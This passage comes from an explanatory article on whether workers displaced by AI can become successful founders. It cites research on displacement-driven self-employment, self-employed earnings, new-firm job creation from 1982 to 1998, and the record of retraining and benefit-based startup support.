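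If experience still matters, the shortage of first jobs could also mean fewer good founders later. A 24-year-old who can't get a job in insurance won't spend the next ten years learning which parts of the industry work badly. Résumé matching on Idealab.ai can't do much for people with little work experience.

Older workers who lose their jobs are better equipped to start a business because they know an industry and may have former colleagues to recruit and clients to call. They also take a bigger risk, since many have a mortgage or children. In the Federal Reserve's 2024 household survey, only 55% of American adults had set aside enough money to cover three months of expenses, and few new businesses can support their owner within three months.

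Whether people can move into a new business also depends on their old job. City AM's *Anthropic*, which covers an earlier study by the company, lists computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry workers among the most exposed to AI. A programmer can write a product and sell it. A customer service representative usually needs someone else to build the product, though current AI tools make it easier to try.

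### Starting a business after losing a job

Losing a job leads some people to start a business. Jenny von Greiff's *Displacement and Self-Employment Entry* (2009) followed Swedish workers whose workplaces closed in the late 1980s. Losing their job almost doubled their chance of becoming self-employed the next year. But few employees become self-employed in a normal year, so even twice as many is a small minority.

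For *Forced Entrepreneurs* (2022), Isaac Hacamo and Kristoph Kleiner studied the employment histories of 640,000 American workers. They found that graduates were more likely to become founders if unemployment was high when they left college. These graduates' firms were also more likely to survive, innovate and attract venture capital than firms started by choice.

Hacamo and Kleiner's explanation is that a bad job market pushes people who would otherwise have taken well-paid jobs into starting businesses. This is encouraging for Gross, because AI may now be keeping similar graduates out of such jobs. But the people studied were all college graduates, and the study doesn't suggest that a laid-off data entry worker would do as well.

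German evidence on a broader group is more mixed. Marco Caliendo and three co-authors compared ordinary founders with unemployed people who received a government subsidy to start a business. After 19 months, more of the subsidised businesses were still open, but their owners earned less and the businesses grew more slowly. Some subsidised businesses may have lasted because their owners had no better job to go to.

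Most founders in the current AI boom don't seem to have lost their jobs. Bena and colleagues traced the careers of startup founders in industries exposed to AI and found that they had typically left employers that were expanding. Their pay had been similar to other founders' and didn't appear to fall when they started their companies. The researchers conclude that opportunity attracted these founders. They could match founders to LinkedIn profiles for only about a third of the startups, and their startup database favours innovative companies, so they may have missed people such as a laid-off designer who now freelances.

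*Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?* also found that ordinary workers in occupations where AI can help with the work were more likely to become self-employed after ChatGPT's release. The result doesn't separate those who saw an opportunity from those who feared for their jobs.

The clearest evidence of a mismatch between the lost jobs and the new ones comes from *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which studied American startups whose staff did many tasks that AI could help with. Within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, these startups had cut staff, mainly junior employees and those who carried out other people's plans. New firms created enough jobs to offset the total lost, as Gross predicts. But the new jobs were more senior, and the people who had lost theirs spent longer unemployed and then moved to lower-paid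 work less exposed to AI.

Suppose ten junior programmers lose their jobs at $80,000 a year, and new firms hire ten senior engineers at $160,000. Employment hasn't changed and total pay has doubled, but none of the ten juniors has a job.

People who lose their jobs to technology take about a month longer than other laid-off workers to find a new one and lose more than 3% of their real earnings, according to Goldman research reported in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Layoff Warning*. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the damage is greatest for workers aged 35 and over. That is close to the age at which people start the most successful companies, so the laid-off workers with the most to offer as founders also have the strongest reason to look for an alternative to another job.

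### What self-employment pays

Gross expects millions of small firms to spread wealth more evenly. Whether they do depends on how much their owners earn and how widely those earnings vary.

Barton Hamilton's *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?* (2000) compared self-employed American men with employees in the 1980s. After ten years in business, the typical owner earned 35% less than he could have expected as an employee. A few owners earned so much that the average was well above what the typical owner made. Many presumably stayed in business because they liked being their own boss.

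The true gap is probably smaller. Erik Hurst, Geng Li and Benjamin Pugsley later estimated that self-employed people leave out about a quarter of their income in household surveys. If Hamilton's owners did the same, they really earned about 87% of what a job would have paid them (0.65 ÷ 0.75), so the gap was 13%.

American employees also get benefits that business owners have to buy for themselves. The table compares a single person earning $60,000 as an employee and as an owner, using average health insurance costs from a 2025 employer survey by KFF, a health research organisation.

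| | Employee | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Salary or profit | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Social Security and Medicare taxes | −$4,600 | −$8,500 |
| Health insurance | −$1,400 | −$9,300 |
| Left before income tax | $54,000 | $42,200 |

The owner would need a profit of about $74,000 to be as well off as the employee. Tax deductions and insurance subsidies lower that figure for some owners, but owners get no paid holidays and usually can't claim unemployment benefit if the business closes.

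Suppose ten people lose jobs that paid $60,000 each and all start businesses. One earns $240,000, three earn $60,000 each and six earn $30,000 each. Their total income is still $600,000, but six of the ten now earn half as much as before, and one earns four times as much. If earnings were spread roughly like this, Gross's one-person companies would make incomes less equal than they were under the jobs they replaced.

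Gross could fairly reply that the old jobs are gone anyway. Six people with $30,000 each are better off than six people with nothing, so the same businesses would reduce inequality compared with long-term unemployment. But most people who lose a job find another, so for many the realistic choice is between a business and a somewhat worse job.

### New jobs in other years and other places

The computing era offers some support for Gross's claim, but the shift to new firms took decades. Esposito and Zhang (2026) calculated in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that brand-new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year from 1982 to 1998, while existing firms lost jobs overall. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later had 42% of all private payroll jobs.

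The first of these comparisons overstates new firms' contribution to job growth, because a firm in its first year can only add jobs. If it closes a year later, the lost jobs count as losses at existing firms. The 42% is more meaningful because it measures jobs that lasted.

Esposito and Zhang also compared industries by how exposed they were to automation. In the more exposed ones, older firms had already fallen behind by 1982, and new firms had barely begun to make up the difference. By 1998, too late for a clerk who lost a job in 1982, new firms seemed to have made up more than half of the shortfall, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero.

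For the current period, up to early 2026, they found no link between an industry's exposure to AI and its job gains or losses. They say their model predicts no link this early, but admit that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment. Both work for micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI models.

Future job losses may come in bursts. Goldman expects AI to displace about one in 11 American workers, or some 15 million people, over ten years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that companies have historically saved such layoffs for recessions. If the losses were spread evenly, the 1.5 million workers displaced each year would need about 375,000 extra new firms with four employees each, assuming none of them found work at existing companies. If half of the 15 million lost their jobs in a two-year recession,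 they would need almost a million extra firms a year, while customers were spending less and banks were lending less.

The new work may also be far from the people who need it. Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centres has added 319,000 jobs above the normal trend since 2022, well above its count of AI layoffs. These jobs don't come from startups, but they show that new jobs can outnumber layoffs and still be out of reach for the people laid off. A graphic designer in New York can't easily become an electrician in St. Francisville, Louisiana, where one of the data centres is being built, and the work there ends when the building is finished.

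New firms could be spread more evenly, like the extra American startups that Bena and colleagues found. In China, though, new firms increased mainly in areas that already had AI skills. The problem is harder across borders, because a back-office worker laid off by a British bank gains little from a California startup that sells the bank its software.

### What support would have to do

Wilmers and colleagues call on governments to provide retraining and income support. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* quotes their reason: "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with." Unemployment benefit in the United States has the same limitation, because it normally requires a record of recent earnings. A few states pay unemployed people an allowance while they start a business instead of looking for work,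 but a new graduate who has never had a job usually can't get it.

Training has had disappointing results. Goldman found that retraining can help displaced workers but doesn't guarantee them a job, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). Training people to start businesses may do even less. In Project GATE, a large American experiment, the government offered free business training to randomly chosen applicants. Robert Fairlie, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman found that the training made unemployed people more likely to own a business for a while, but the effect faded. The training had no detectable effect on sales, earnings or the number of employees. An AI tutor that stays with a founder for years might do better than a short course, but no one has tested that on a similar scale.

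A loan would pay for a truck or a shop, but the founder would still bear the risk. Someone who borrows $50,000 at 10% interest over five years has to pay back about $1,060 a month, starting before the business has many customers. Lenders also prefer borrowers with a steady income, which a laid-off worker has just lost.

Income support has the best record of getting more people to start businesses. In 2002 France began letting unemployed people keep their right to benefits while they tried to start a business. Johan Hombert, Antoinette Schoar, David Sraer and David Thesmar found that many more people started businesses after the change. Their firms were smaller at first than firms founded before it, but survived and grew about as well.

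But the jobs at these new firms replaced jobs at existing firms almost one for one. The new firms were more productive, so France still benefited, but they added hardly any jobs overall. Gross's argument depends on new businesses that serve customers nobody served before, and paying more people to start companies doesn't ensure they will start that kind.
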